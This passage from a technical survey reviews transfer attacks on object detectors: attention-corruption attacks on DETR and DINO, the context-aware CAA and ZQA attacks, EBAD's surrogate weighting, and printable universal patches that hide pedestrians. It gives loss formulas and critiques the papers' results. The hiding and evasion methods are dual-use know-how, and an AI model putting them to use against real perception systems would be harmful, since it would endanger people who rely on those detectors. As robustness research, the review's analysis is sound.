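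AFOG's map does not appear to be a shared property of detectors. Yahn and colleagues found that it can differ between detectors for the same image, and that detectors with nearly identical normal predictions made different errors under attack. To test whether detectors share any part of the map, researchers could learn it on one detector, keep it fixed, and optimise only the perturbation on another. If it helped the attack as much as a map learned on the second detector, it would reflect something the two have in common. A shuffled map would serve as a control.

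### Attacking self-attention directly

Yahn and colleagues also looked at DETR's own self-attention. On the original image, a point on an elephant attended strongly to the rest of the elephant, but by the eighth step of the attack this pattern was gone. The pattern survived in two images where AFOG failed. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) therefore attacked the encoder's self-attention directly, without using the detector's boxes or class scores in the loss.

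For each position, self-attention computes a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$ from the features. The attention weights and the output are

$$z_{ts}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_{r}e^{z_{tr}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_s a_{ts}v_s$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The logit $z_{ts}$ measures how well the query at position $t$ matches the key at position $s$. An encoder layer has several attention heads, which each do this with different parameters.

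Jayasundara and colleagues first select the set $O$ of positions inside the boxes that the detector finds in the original image. They then choose a corrupted row of logits $z^*_t$ for each of these positions and minimise the squared error

$$L=\frac{1}{|O|\,S}\sum_{t\in O}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(z_{ts}(x+\delta)-z^*_{ts}\big)^2$$

averaged over the heads, where $S$ is the number of positions. They tried four corrupted targets. Dispersion sets all logits to zero, re-ranking reverses their order, permutation shuffles them, and peak suppression moves the highest value to the position that had the lowest and flattens the rest. The table shows each target for a row with three logits, together with the mAP it produced on DETR with ResNet-50 and DINO with Swin-L:

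| Target | Logits | Attention weights | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression | 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation | 1, 0, 4 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.94 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

With random noise of the same size, DETR scored 39.9 and DINO scored 56.2. DINO uses deformable attention, in which each position reads from only a few points whose locations the network computes. In DINO, the loss acts on the weights of these points, not their locations.

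The attack targets logits because softmax saturates. When Jayasundara and colleagues applied the dispersion loss to the attention weights instead, DETR's mAP fell only to 7.96. Attacking the last of DETR's six encoder layers, which feeds directly into the decoder, reduced mAP to 0.97, while attacking the first reduced it only to 3.60.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, because their attack succeeded with all four targets. On DETR, their attack is much stronger than AFOG at the same budget and number of steps, but they compare it only with AFOG's general version. With dispersion, their attack was weaker than AFOG's vanishing version on all six DINO detectors they tested, leaving, for example, an mAP of 4.18 compared with 1.5 for ResNet-50 and 11.56 compared with 4.1 for EVA. Only re-ranking and peak suppression, which they report for Swin-L,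 did better than the vanishing version on that detector. An output-based loss can therefore do as much damage to DINO without targeting attention.

The perturbation also reaches the encoder only through the backbone, so it can't change the queries and keys without changing the backbone's features, which changes the value vectors too. All four targets may succeed because each requires a large distortion of the features. Random noise is too weak a control to rule this out, and a feature loss such as OSFD's, with the same budget and steps, would be better. A more direct test would run the detector on the altered image but insert the attention weights from the original image. If the detections returned, the corrupted attention would be the cause; otherwise, the damage would lie mainly in the features.

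Jayasundara and colleagues tested transfer only between DETR and DINO, both with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Surrogate and target | No attack | AFOG | Encoder attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | 49.2 | 17.81 | 12.19 |
| DINO to DETR | 42.1 | 13.20 | 12.35 |

The perturbations transferred well even though the two detectors use different types of attention, but their common backbone could explain this. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports transfer between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 versions of models, and even between object detection and segmentation. AFOG's loss does not involve self-attention, yet its perturbations transferred almost as well from DINO to DETR. AugTrans used a Faster R-CNN surrogate, which has the same type of backbone but no encoder attention. It did even more damage to both detectors with a smaller budget, though with stronger transformations.

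Testing the attack on two more detectors would help to separate the explanations. A DINO with a Swin backbone shares the surrogate's encoder design but not its backbone, while a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 shares the backbone but has no encoder. If the attack transfers by corrupting attention, it should do more damage than an equally strong feature loss on DINO, but not on Faster R-CNN.

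## Losses for choosing the wrong label: scene context and several surrogates

A mislabelling attack transfers less readily if the attacker picks the false label in advance than if any wrong label counts as success. Suppose a surrogate and a target detector both give a horse raw scores of 6 for "horse", 4 for "sheep" and 0 for "cat", and the attacker wants "cat". On the surrogate, the perturbation lowers "horse" by 7 and raises "cat" by 7, so "cat" wins. If only half of this change carries over to the target, its scores become 2.5 for "horse", 4 for "sheep" and 3.5 for "cat", so it mislabels the horse as a sheep instead of a cat.

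*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) shows this failure in an image of a horse. In another image, the attack was meant to make the detector label a dog as a boat, but the dog went undetected. A detector can only give an object the chosen label if it still finds the object, so the attack has to change the class without lowering the confidence too far. Objects accidentally went undetected more often when the perturbation budget was small. Targeted attacks are also difficult on image classifiers, even though classifiers don't have to detect an object before labelling the image. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, attribute this to narrow decision regions, meaning that only a narrow range of images receives any particular label.

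### Context-Aware Transfer Attacks

A detector's score for an object can depend on what surrounds it, so Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, tried to make the false label fit the scene. Their attack, CAA, relabels one "victim" object and also relabels or adds "helper" objects whose labels often occur together with the victim's new label.

CAA first counts how often each pair of classes appears together in a collection of labelled images. For each pair, it also records the usual distance between the two objects' centres, and the usual height and width of one object when the other is present. It divides all lengths by the image's diagonal to make images of different sizes comparable.

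Suppose an image shows a dog, a sofa and a television, and the attacker wants the dog reported as a boat. Boats never appear with sofas or televisions in the collection, so the other two objects need new labels as well. The table gives invented counts for four possible labels:

| | Boat | Person | Bird | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 50 | 300 | 30 | 40 |
| Bird | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
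| Bus | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 |

The "boat" row adds up to 100, so CAA converts it into probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. It draws a label for the sofa from this row, most likely "person", and then draws one for the television. Because the draws are independent, there is a 4% chance that one object becomes a bird and the other a bus, even though birds and buses never appear together. If CAA needs more helpers than the image has objects, it adds one at the average distance and size. For example, if people are on average 0.15 diagonals tall and 0.2 diagonals from a boat, then in an image with a diagonal of 1,000 pixels, CAA would add a person 150 pixels tall and 200 pixels from the dog.

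The plan is now a list $O'$ of boxes with labels and confidence scores, such as a boat in place of the dog, a person in place of the sofa and a bird in place of the television. CAA minimises

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i L_i(x+\delta,O')$$

where $L_i$ is the training loss of surrogate $i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. This is TOG's mislabelling loss, with more labels changed and more than one surrogate. The co-occurrence statistics affect only the list. No term in the loss measures how plausible the scene is.

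CAA begins without helpers and adds one at a time, up to five. After each round, it queries the target detector and stops if the detector outputs the chosen label. It makes at most six queries and uses them only to decide when to stop.

Cai, Xie and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and tested 500 images from each of two datasets. For each image, they chose a random label not already present. An attack counted as a success if the target detector reported this label in a box whose IoU with the victim object exceeded 0.3, even if it still reported the original label. The table gives the average success rate in percent on six target detectors, two of them transformers. "Random helpers" have random labels and locations.

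| Dataset and budget | No helpers | Random helpers | Context-based helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 10 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, 20 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| PASCAL VOC, 30 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| COCO, 10 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| COCO, 20 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| COCO, 30 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 34.9 |

Context-based helpers always did better than random ones, but only by 2.5 to 5.4 points. In every row except COCO with a budget of 10, most of the improvement came from adding helpers, even random ones.

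Some of that larger improvement may come from repeated attempts. An attack without helpers gets one try, while an attack with five helpers gets up to six and needs only one to work. If each try had an independent 10% chance, six tries would succeed 47% of the time. Real tries on the same image aren't independent, but the experiment can't separate the effect of extra tries from that of the helpers. The comparison between random and context-based helpers doesn't have this problem.

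An attacker may not need the target detector's training images to collect co-occurrence statistics. Cai, Xie and colleagues compared the co-occurrence tables of PASCAL VOC and COCO row by row and found an average correlation of 0.90.

### Zero-Query Transfer Attacks

Some defences use context by checking whether the detected objects plausibly belong together, and treat an odd combination as a sign of attack. *ADC* (2021) presented an attack designed to evade such checks. ZQA, a later zero-query attack by Cai, Rane and colleagues, relabels the whole scene at once and makes a single attempt, without feedback from the target detector.

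A list of labels passes their check only if every pair in it has appeared together in the training data. With the invented counts above, "boat, person, bird" passes and "boat, bird, bus" fails.

The more advanced version of ZQA also considers which changes are easy to make. Before the attack, it estimates a matrix $M(a,b)$, the probability that a perturbation with a given budget turns an object of class $a$ into class $b$ on the surrogate. For every object other than the victim, it then picks

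$$b^*=\arg\max_{b\in T}M(a,b)$$

where $T$ is the set of labels that co-occur with the chosen one. Suppose that the sofa becomes a boat with probability 0.2, a person with 0.4, a bird with 0.3 and a bus with 0.6, while the television's probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. ZQA would turn the sofa into a bus and the television into a bird, and the scene would fail the check. The published algorithm compares each new label only with "boat", so it does not guarantee a consistent scene. Comparing each candidate with all the labels already chosen would solve this, and here it would make the television a bus as well.

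As in CAA, the attack then minimises the surrogate's training loss for the complete list. The table shows results on PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the target columns give averages over RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox. An attack succeeds only if the detector gives the victim object the chosen label and the scene passes the check.

| Labels for the other objects | Surrogate, budget 20 | Targets, budget 20 | Surrogate, budget 50 | Targets, budget 50 |
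|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.2 | 27.6 | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| Consistent | 87.4 | 47.0 | 90.0 | 50.9 |
| Consistent and easy | 88.2 | 49.6 | 92.6 | 56.5 |

The large gap between random and consistent labels is weak evidence about transfer, because random plans often fail the check even when the perturbation does what the attacker intended. The success rate of random plans on the surrogate stays near 35% when the perturbation budget rises from 20 to 50, which suggests that the check was the main obstacle.

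The last two rows are a better comparison, because both plans aim for consistent scenes. Choosing easy labels raised success on the targets by 2.6 and 5.6 points, although the probabilities came from Faster R-CNN alone. Some pairs of classes therefore seem easy to confuse on several detectors, not just on the surrogate.

Cai, Rane and colleagues also tested a version with feedback, which starts with the victim object and relabels one more object after each failure. With a budget of 20, its average success on the targets rose from 31.9% on the first try to 61.7% after five rounds of feedback, by which point it had overtaken the best single-attempt plan.

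### Combining surrogates in EBAD

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on several surrogates, hoping that what misleads all of them will also mislead an unknown detector. This is simple for image classifiers because most use the same cross-entropy loss, but detectors' losses combine different terms on different scales. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) found that YOLOv3's loss for a targeted attack was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN. If an attacker adds the two without rescaling them, YOLOv3 determines most of the perturbation.

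Their attack, EBAD, corrects for this by giving surrogate $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j(x,O')}{N\,L_i(x,O')}$$

With losses of 60 for YOLOv3 and 1 for Faster R-CNN, the weights are 0.51 and 30.5, and both weighted losses equal 30.5. Suppose that at one pixel the gradients are 6 for YOLOv3 and −1 for Faster R-CNN. Their unweighted sum is 5, so the step follows YOLOv3's gradient. The weighted gradients are about 3 and −30.5, so the step now follows Faster R-CNN's gradient.

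Equal losses do not guarantee equal influence, as the example shows. The weighted gradient is proportional to

$$\sum_i\frac{\nabla_x L_i}{L_i}=\nabla_x\sum_i\log L_i$$

so at the start, EBAD values a 10% reduction in either loss equally. This removes the effect of arbitrary scale. But a detector whose loss is large and nearly flat still has little influence on the step.

EBAD then adjusts the weights by querying the target detector. It computes a perturbation, measures the target detector's loss on the altered image, raises or lowers one weight, and keeps whichever value gives the lowest loss. It repeats this for each weight in turn until the attack succeeds or the queries run out. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) had introduced a similar search for image classifiers.

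EBAD goes beyond a pure transfer attack because its weight search uses information about how close each failed attempt came to succeeding, while CAA only checks whether an attempt succeeded. The training loss of most detectors also depends on candidate boxes that an ordinary user never sees. Winter and colleagues include both attacks in their benchmark and describe EBAD's setting as grey-box.

Cai, Tan and Asif used the same surrogates and success rule as CAA, but no helpers. The table gives the average success rate on five target detectors for PASCAL VOC, with up to five queries for the weight search:

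| Attack | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.8 | 17.1 | 19.1 |
| Weight search only | 24.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Balanced weights only | 27.9 | 43.0 | 48.0 |
| Balanced weights and search | 48.7 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| CAA | 27.2 | 43.2 | 49.4 |

Only the attacks without a search rely purely on transfer. On average, balancing the weights alone more than doubled the success rate of equal weights and roughly matched that of CAA, without helpers or queries. But on DETR, with a budget of 20, CAA reached 34.0%, compared with 21.6% for balanced weights.

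CAA always weights Faster R-CNN's loss four times as heavily as YOLOv3's, but balancing the two losses would require a much larger ratio. CAA's helpers and EBAD's balancing might work well together, but neither paper combines them. Winter and colleagues also report that CAA applies its budget to each step instead of to the total perturbation, which complicates comparing the two attacks.

More surrogates appeared to help a great deal. With a budget of 10, EBAD's average success rose as follows:

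| Surrogates | Average success |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 28.7 |
| + YOLOv3 | 48.7 |
| + FCOS | 57.4 |
| + Grid R-CNN | 66.3 |
| + SSD | 67.7 |

But all the larger ensembles used the search over relative weights, which a single surrogate doesn't have. Without the search, the balanced pair of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 reached only 27.9%, slightly less than the 28.7% for Faster R-CNN alone. The increase from 28.7% to 48.7% therefore came from the search's queries, and the second surrogate contributed mainly by making that search possible.

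Cai, Tan and Asif tested ensemble size on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. On a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, going from one surrogate to five without queries raised the share of pixels with the chosen label from 10% to 24%. Twenty queries then raised it to 69%.

The choice of surrogates also affects the attack's success. With a budget of 20, replacing YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR raised EBAD's success on DETR from 48.0% to 56.0%, possibly because Deformable DETR is more similar to DETR.

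EBAD can also make objects vanish, which is much easier. With five surrogates and ten queries, it lowered the mAP of ATSS from 0.54 to 0.00. Targeted perturbations computed on detectors had little effect on a segmentation network, and those computed on segmentation networks almost never produced the chosen label on a detector. An ensemble with both kinds of surrogate, combined with the weight search, had a success rate of 60% to 70% on each task with a budget of 10.

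All the detectors in the CAA, ZQA and EBAD experiments were trained on COCO. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that such overlap in training data makes transfer attacks look stronger than they would be against a truly unknown model. The success rates above may therefore overstate how well these attacks would work on a detector trained on other images.

### The logit-margin loss

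CAA, ZQA and EBAD all use the surrogates' ordinary training losses. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, changed the classification term instead. The usual cross-entropy loss saturates as the surrogate becomes confident in the chosen class $t$. Their replacement, based on the raw scores $z_i$, is

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t$$

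which always lowers the strongest competing class and raises the chosen one at full strength. The attack can thus keep widening the lead on the surrogate, and a wider lead is more likely to survive on another detector. DAG's loss also subtracts raw scores, but it always pushes down the true class. The margin loss would switch from "horse" to "sheep" as soon as "sheep" became the main competitor.

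Ding, Sun and colleagues argue that the fading cross-entropy gradient also makes successive updates too similar when the attack uses momentum. But momentum rescales every gradient to the same total size, so an overall decrease should not matter. A more likely problem is that the classification term becomes weak compared with the objectness and localisation terms in the same loss.

The complete attack adds momentum, random changes of colour, random erasing of parts of the gradient, and a mask that confines the perturbation to the object's box. Ding, Sun and colleagues tried to turn the objects in 2,000 COCO images into people, with a budget of about 13 out of 255. They define the success rate as

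$$1-\frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The highest transfer rate was 82.59%, with RetinaNet as the surrogate and YOLOv8 as the target. The attack reduced YOLOv8's mAP from 0.563 to 0.098. With RetinaNet as the target, the highest rate was 80.58%, with YOLOv8 as the surrogate. On PASCAL VOC, the rate for the same pair was only 49.9%.

These percentages are not comparable with those for CAA, ZQA or EBAD, because this definition of success measures lost accuracy, whether or not the detector reports "person". If a perturbation made the detector miss every object, its success rate would be 100% by this definition and 0% by CAA's.

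The same limitation affects the tests of each component. With full access to YOLOv8, the attack lowered mAP to 0.168 with the random transformations, to 0.107 once it also used the margin loss, and to 0.057 with the mask. The last improvement is surprising, because a perturbation that can cover the whole image can do everything a masked one can. The unmasked attack may have used its 15 steps for less useful changes to the background. When Ding, Sun and colleagues transferred perturbations from YOLOv8 to RetinaNet, the four combinations of components they tried lowered mAP to between 0.268 and 0.108, and the complete attack lowered it most. They show example images in which a detector labels every object "person", but they do not report how often this happened.

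## Universal patches and printed patterns

Most of the attacks above compute a new perturbation for every image. An attacker can't do this for a camera, because they don't know in advance what image it will record. They need a universal patch, a single visible pattern that hides an object in many different images. Its pixels can take any value, so the usual perturbation budget doesn't apply, but the patch covers only part of the object.

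### The universal-patch loss

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, computed patches that hide people. Their loss has a form that most later attacks share:

$$L(P)=\mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\Big[\ell\big(z(R_\theta(I,P))\big)\Big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

Here $P$ is the patch and $I$ is a random training image. $R_\theta$ draws the patch onto every person in the image, with random changes $\theta$ to the patch's position, angle, brightness and contrast. The surrogate outputs a list of scores $z$, and $\ell$ turns the list into one number. The attacker can't compute the expectation exactly, so each step averages over a small batch of images with new random changes.

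The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 100, 110 and 120 has a total variation of 20, while a row with values 100, 200 and 120 has a total variation of 180. Wu and colleagues include this penalty because shrinking the patch leaves some of its pixels with almost no influence on the image. Without the penalty, those pixels would keep their random starting values.

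Averaging over images keeps the patch from overfitting to one photograph, but not from overfitting to the surrogate.

### Highest score, mean score or all scores above a threshold

Attacks differ in the function $\ell$. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, minimise the highest raw score in the image. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, minimise the mean confidence. Wu and colleagues penalise every raw score above −1:

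$$\ell_{\text{max}}=\max_i z_i,\qquad \ell_{\text{mean}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(z_i),\qquad \ell_{\text{thr}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z_i+1,\,0)^2$$

The formula for the mean assumes that the confidences are sigmoid probabilities. For an image with four candidate boxes, the three functions give the boxes these weights in the gradient:

| Function | $z=3$ | $z=1$ | $z=-0.5$ | $z=-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
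| Highest score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean probability | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| Squared excess over −1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Minimizing the highest detection score in an image suits an attack meant to make objects vanish, but each optimization step uses only one box per image. Once that box's score has fallen far enough, another box has the highest score. As written, the formula can also select an object without a patch, such as a parked car, whose score the patch can hardly change.

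The mean probability saturates, so it gives the most confident box about a fifth of the weight of the box at −0.5, which the detector may not report. The squared excess instead concentrates its weight on confident boxes. Wu and colleagues chose the cut-off at −1 so that the patch would not use its limited capacity on boxes already far below the threshold. Because their loss is a sum, it still gives more weight to people covered by many boxes.

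None of these studies compares the three functions on the same surrogate with the same training, so it is unclear which one transfers best.

### Transfer between detectors, classes and datasets

Wu and colleagues carried out an early systematic study of how patches transfer. They trained each patch on 10,000 COCO images of people and tested it on several detectors. R50-C4 and R50-FPN are versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, and only R50-FPN has a feature pyramid. The table gives the average precision for people:

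| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| From R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| From R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| From YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| From YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| From YOLOv2 and R50-FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |

Patches trained on YOLOv2 worked well on Faster R-CNN, but patches trained on Faster R-CNN worked much less well on YOLOv3. The YOLOv2 patch was slightly more effective against both Faster R-CNN detectors than the patches trained on them, which suggests that the optimisation on Faster R-CNN did not find the strongest patches. On these detectors the loss lowers only the objectness of region proposals, and Wu and colleagues trained the patches on much smaller images than they used for testing.

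Adding a second surrogate did not always help. The patch trained against both YOLOv2 and R50-FPN left YOLOv3 at 39.0, compared with 18.1 for the patch trained against YOLOv2 alone. The joint patch's results resemble those of the R50-FPN patch, so R50-FPN probably dominated the combined loss, which adds the two detectors' penalties without weighting them. EBAD later corrected the same kind of imbalance.

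Patches also affected classes they were not trained on. On PASCAL VOC, the patch for people lowered the average precision for horses from 84.5 to 8.3 and for buses from 82.9 to 13.5. The patches trained on horses and on buses lowered the average precision for their own classes less, to 27.9 and 18.4. A grey patch lowered it to 22.7 for horses, so the horse patch was no better than covering part of the horse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch for people works so widely because people appear alongside most other objects. It may also be better trained, since COCO has far more pictures of people than of horses.

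The patches kept much of their effect on people in PASCAL VOC and in INRIA, a small collection of photographs of people. They also worked on detectors trained on PASCAL VOC instead of COCO.

### T-SEA

Huang and colleagues use a single surrogate but vary it to imitate an ensemble. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$. T-SEA multiplies this correction by a random factor:

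$$z+(\beta+\alpha-\beta\alpha)\,F(z)$$

The value of $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. The factor is 1 when $\beta=1$, so the block works normally, and $\alpha$ when $\beta=0$. If $z=4$ and $F(z)=2$, the normal output is 6, and the varied output lies between 4 and 8. T-SEA also makes small random changes to the training images and hides a random part of the patch in most steps, so that the attack doesn't depend on any one area of the pattern.

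Huang and colleagues motivate these variations with a bound from learning theory. With probability $1-q$, a model's expected error $R$ on new data is at most

$$R\le \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\log c+\log(1/q)}{N}}$$

where $\hat R$ is its error on $N$ training examples and $c$ measures the complexity of the set of models it comes from. They treat the patch as the model, and pairs of an image and a detector as the examples. Varying the surrogate is then meant to increase $N$, and hiding part of the patch to reduce $c$. But the bound requires independent examples. A thousand variants of YOLOv5 have the same head and nearly the same parameters, so they are not equivalent to a thousand different detectors. The bound explains the idea but does not guarantee transfer.

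T-SEA builds on AdvPatch, a patch attack from 2019. The table gives the average mAP on INRIA of the seven detectors other than the surrogate. Huang and colleagues count each detector's output on the original images as correct, so an attack with no effect would score 100.

| Surrogate | AdvPatch | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.5 | 9.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.8 | 10.9 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.2 | 14.2 |
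| SSD | 51.6 | 19.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.3 | 19.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.2 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.9 | 42.4 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.8 | 47.9 |

Faster R-CNN was one of the best surrogates here, and the T-SEA patch trained on it lowered YOLOv3's score to 4.1. The poor transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv3 that Wu and colleagues observed is therefore not a general property of two-stage detectors.

With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, nearly three quarters of T-SEA's improvement over AdvPatch came from better optimisation. Huang and colleagues first changed AdvPatch's learning-rate schedule and the size of the patch during training, which lowered the average from 36.5 to 16.6. The random variations, which imitate an ensemble, then lowered it to 9.2.

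An ablation with YOLOv5 appears to show larger benefits from the variations. From a baseline of 48.25, the average fell to 42.4 with changes to the images, 39.4 with a varied surrogate, 32.5 with part of the patch hidden, and 19.6 with all three together. Huang and colleagues label this baseline their improved version of AdvPatch, but elsewhere they report 48.25 for the original AdvPatch. If the label is wrong, part of the apparent gain from the variations came from better optimisation.

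Changing the test images weakened the attack even on its own surrogate. The YOLOv5 patch, trained on 614 INRIA images, left YOLOv5 with an mAP of 1.4 on other INRIA images but 37.3 on COCO images of people. The average mAP for the other detectors rose from 19.6 to 38.9. Wu and colleagues had found better transfer in the opposite direction, from COCO's varied images to INRIA's simpler ones. A patch can evidently overfit to its training images as well as to its surrogate.

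### TriPatch

TriPatch, by Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, combines three attack terms with a constraint on the patch's appearance. The terms act on the confidence, the position and the overlap of the boxes:

$$L_{\text{det}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}c_n$$

$$L_{\text{iou}}=\frac{1}{|S|\,M}\sum_{n\in S}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{IoU}(B_n,B^*_m)\,c_n$$

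$$L_{\text{nms}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal P}\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\mathrm{IoU}(B_i,B_j)-\tau}\big)\,c_i c_j$$

$S$ contains the boxes $B_n$ that the surrogate labels "person" with a confidence $c_n$ above a threshold. The image contains $M$ real people with boxes $B^*_m$. $\mathcal P$ contains all pairs of the most confident boxes, and $\tau$ is the threshold for non-maximum suppression.

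Yan and colleagues intend the last term to make non-maximum suppression remove more boxes, but minimising it pushes boxes apart, so suppression removes fewer. Suppose two boxes each have a confidence of 0.9, their IoU is 0.7, and $\tau=0.5$. They contribute 0.65 to the loss, and suppression would delete one of them. If their IoU falls to 0.1, the contribution drops to 0.42, but both boxes survive. Halving both confidences instead would reduce the contribution to 0.16. The term therefore probably works mainly by lowering confidence, which the other two terms also do.

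The cross-detector results are hard to interpret because the table's header and the text disagree about which axis shows the surrogate. This excerpt gives the mAP on INRIA, again with the original output counted as correct:

| | YOLOv2 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **YOLOv2** | 0.9 | 37.2 | 5.0 | 44.3 |
| **YOLOv4** | 0.1 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 34.3 |
| **YOLOv5** | 0.3 | 31.9 | 6.2 | 32.2 |
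| **Faster R-CNN** | 1.2 | 36.9 | 10.2 | 28.4 |

The table's header labels the columns as surrogates, but the text describes them as target detectors. A patch from YOLOv5 therefore left Faster R-CNN at 10.2 if the header is right, or 32.2 if the text is. The text's version is more plausible, because the header's would mean that a patch from YOLOv2 lowered YOLOv4 to 0.1 while YOLOv4's own patch left it at 18.9. If the text is right, the result depends much more on the target detector than on the surrogate. YOLOv2 is easy to fool with any of the patches, and Faster R-CNN is hard to fool even with its own.

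Yan and colleagues compare TriPatch with earlier attacks only on the detectors that produced the patches, which does not measure transfer. T-SEA also does much worse in their comparison than in its original paper. On Faster R-CNN, they report an mAP of 31.2 for T-SEA and 28.4 for TriPatch, while Huang and colleagues reported 3.1 for T-SEA. The two papers use different image sizes and lengths of training, so the ranking may depend on the setup. Removing any of the three attack terms weakened the patch, but this ablation also used only the surrogate, YOLOv5.

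### AdvAD

AdvAD, by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trains one patch on two surrogates. For each surrogate, it multiplies the mean confidence by a cross-entropy loss for a chosen label, then adds a smoothness penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{obj}}\cdot L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

The gradient of the product is $L_{\text{cls}}\nabla L_{\text{obj}}+L_{\text{obj}}\nabla L_{\text{cls}}$, so each loss's gradient is weighted by the current value of the other loss. If the surrogate assigns the chosen label a probability near 1, $L_{\text{cls}}$ approaches zero and the attack stops lowering the confidence, even if the detector still reports the object.

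AdvAD also adjusts the surrogates' weights during training. The total loss is $\sum_m\alpha_mL_m$, whose derivative with respect to $\alpha_m$ is $L_m$, so the update is

$$\alpha_m\leftarrow\alpha_m-\eta L_m$$

followed by rescaling. With losses of 0.6 and 0.2, equal weights and $\eta=0.1$, the weights become 0.48 and 0.52. The surrogate that the patch fools least thus loses influence, and if its loss stays higher, the attack gradually abandons it. EBAD's balancing only removes differences in scale, while this rule favours the easier detector.

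The table gives the mAP on COCO, with the surrogates' own results in bold:

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| AdvPatch, from YOLOv5 | **25.2** | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| T-SEA, from YOLOv5 | **28.2** | 34.4 | 40.1 |
| AdvAD, from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | **23.6** | **29.3** | 32.1 |
| AdvAD, from YOLOv5 and SSD | **33.1** | 33.9 | **21.0** |
| AdvAD, from Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 | **28.3** | **29.0** |
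| AdvAD, from all three | **22.9** | **29.4** | **30.7** |

Zhu and colleagues chose YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as their standard surrogates, which leaves SSD as the only unseen detector. AdvAD did better on SSD than AdvPatch and T-SEA, but it also used one more surrogate. The extra surrogate did not always help. The AdvAD patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD left Faster R-CNN at 33.9, about the same as AdvPatch, which used YOLOv5 alone. That AdvAD patch also did less damage to YOLOv5, one of its surrogates, than the patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD did. A shift in the weights from YOLOv5 to SSD would explain this result, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the weights.

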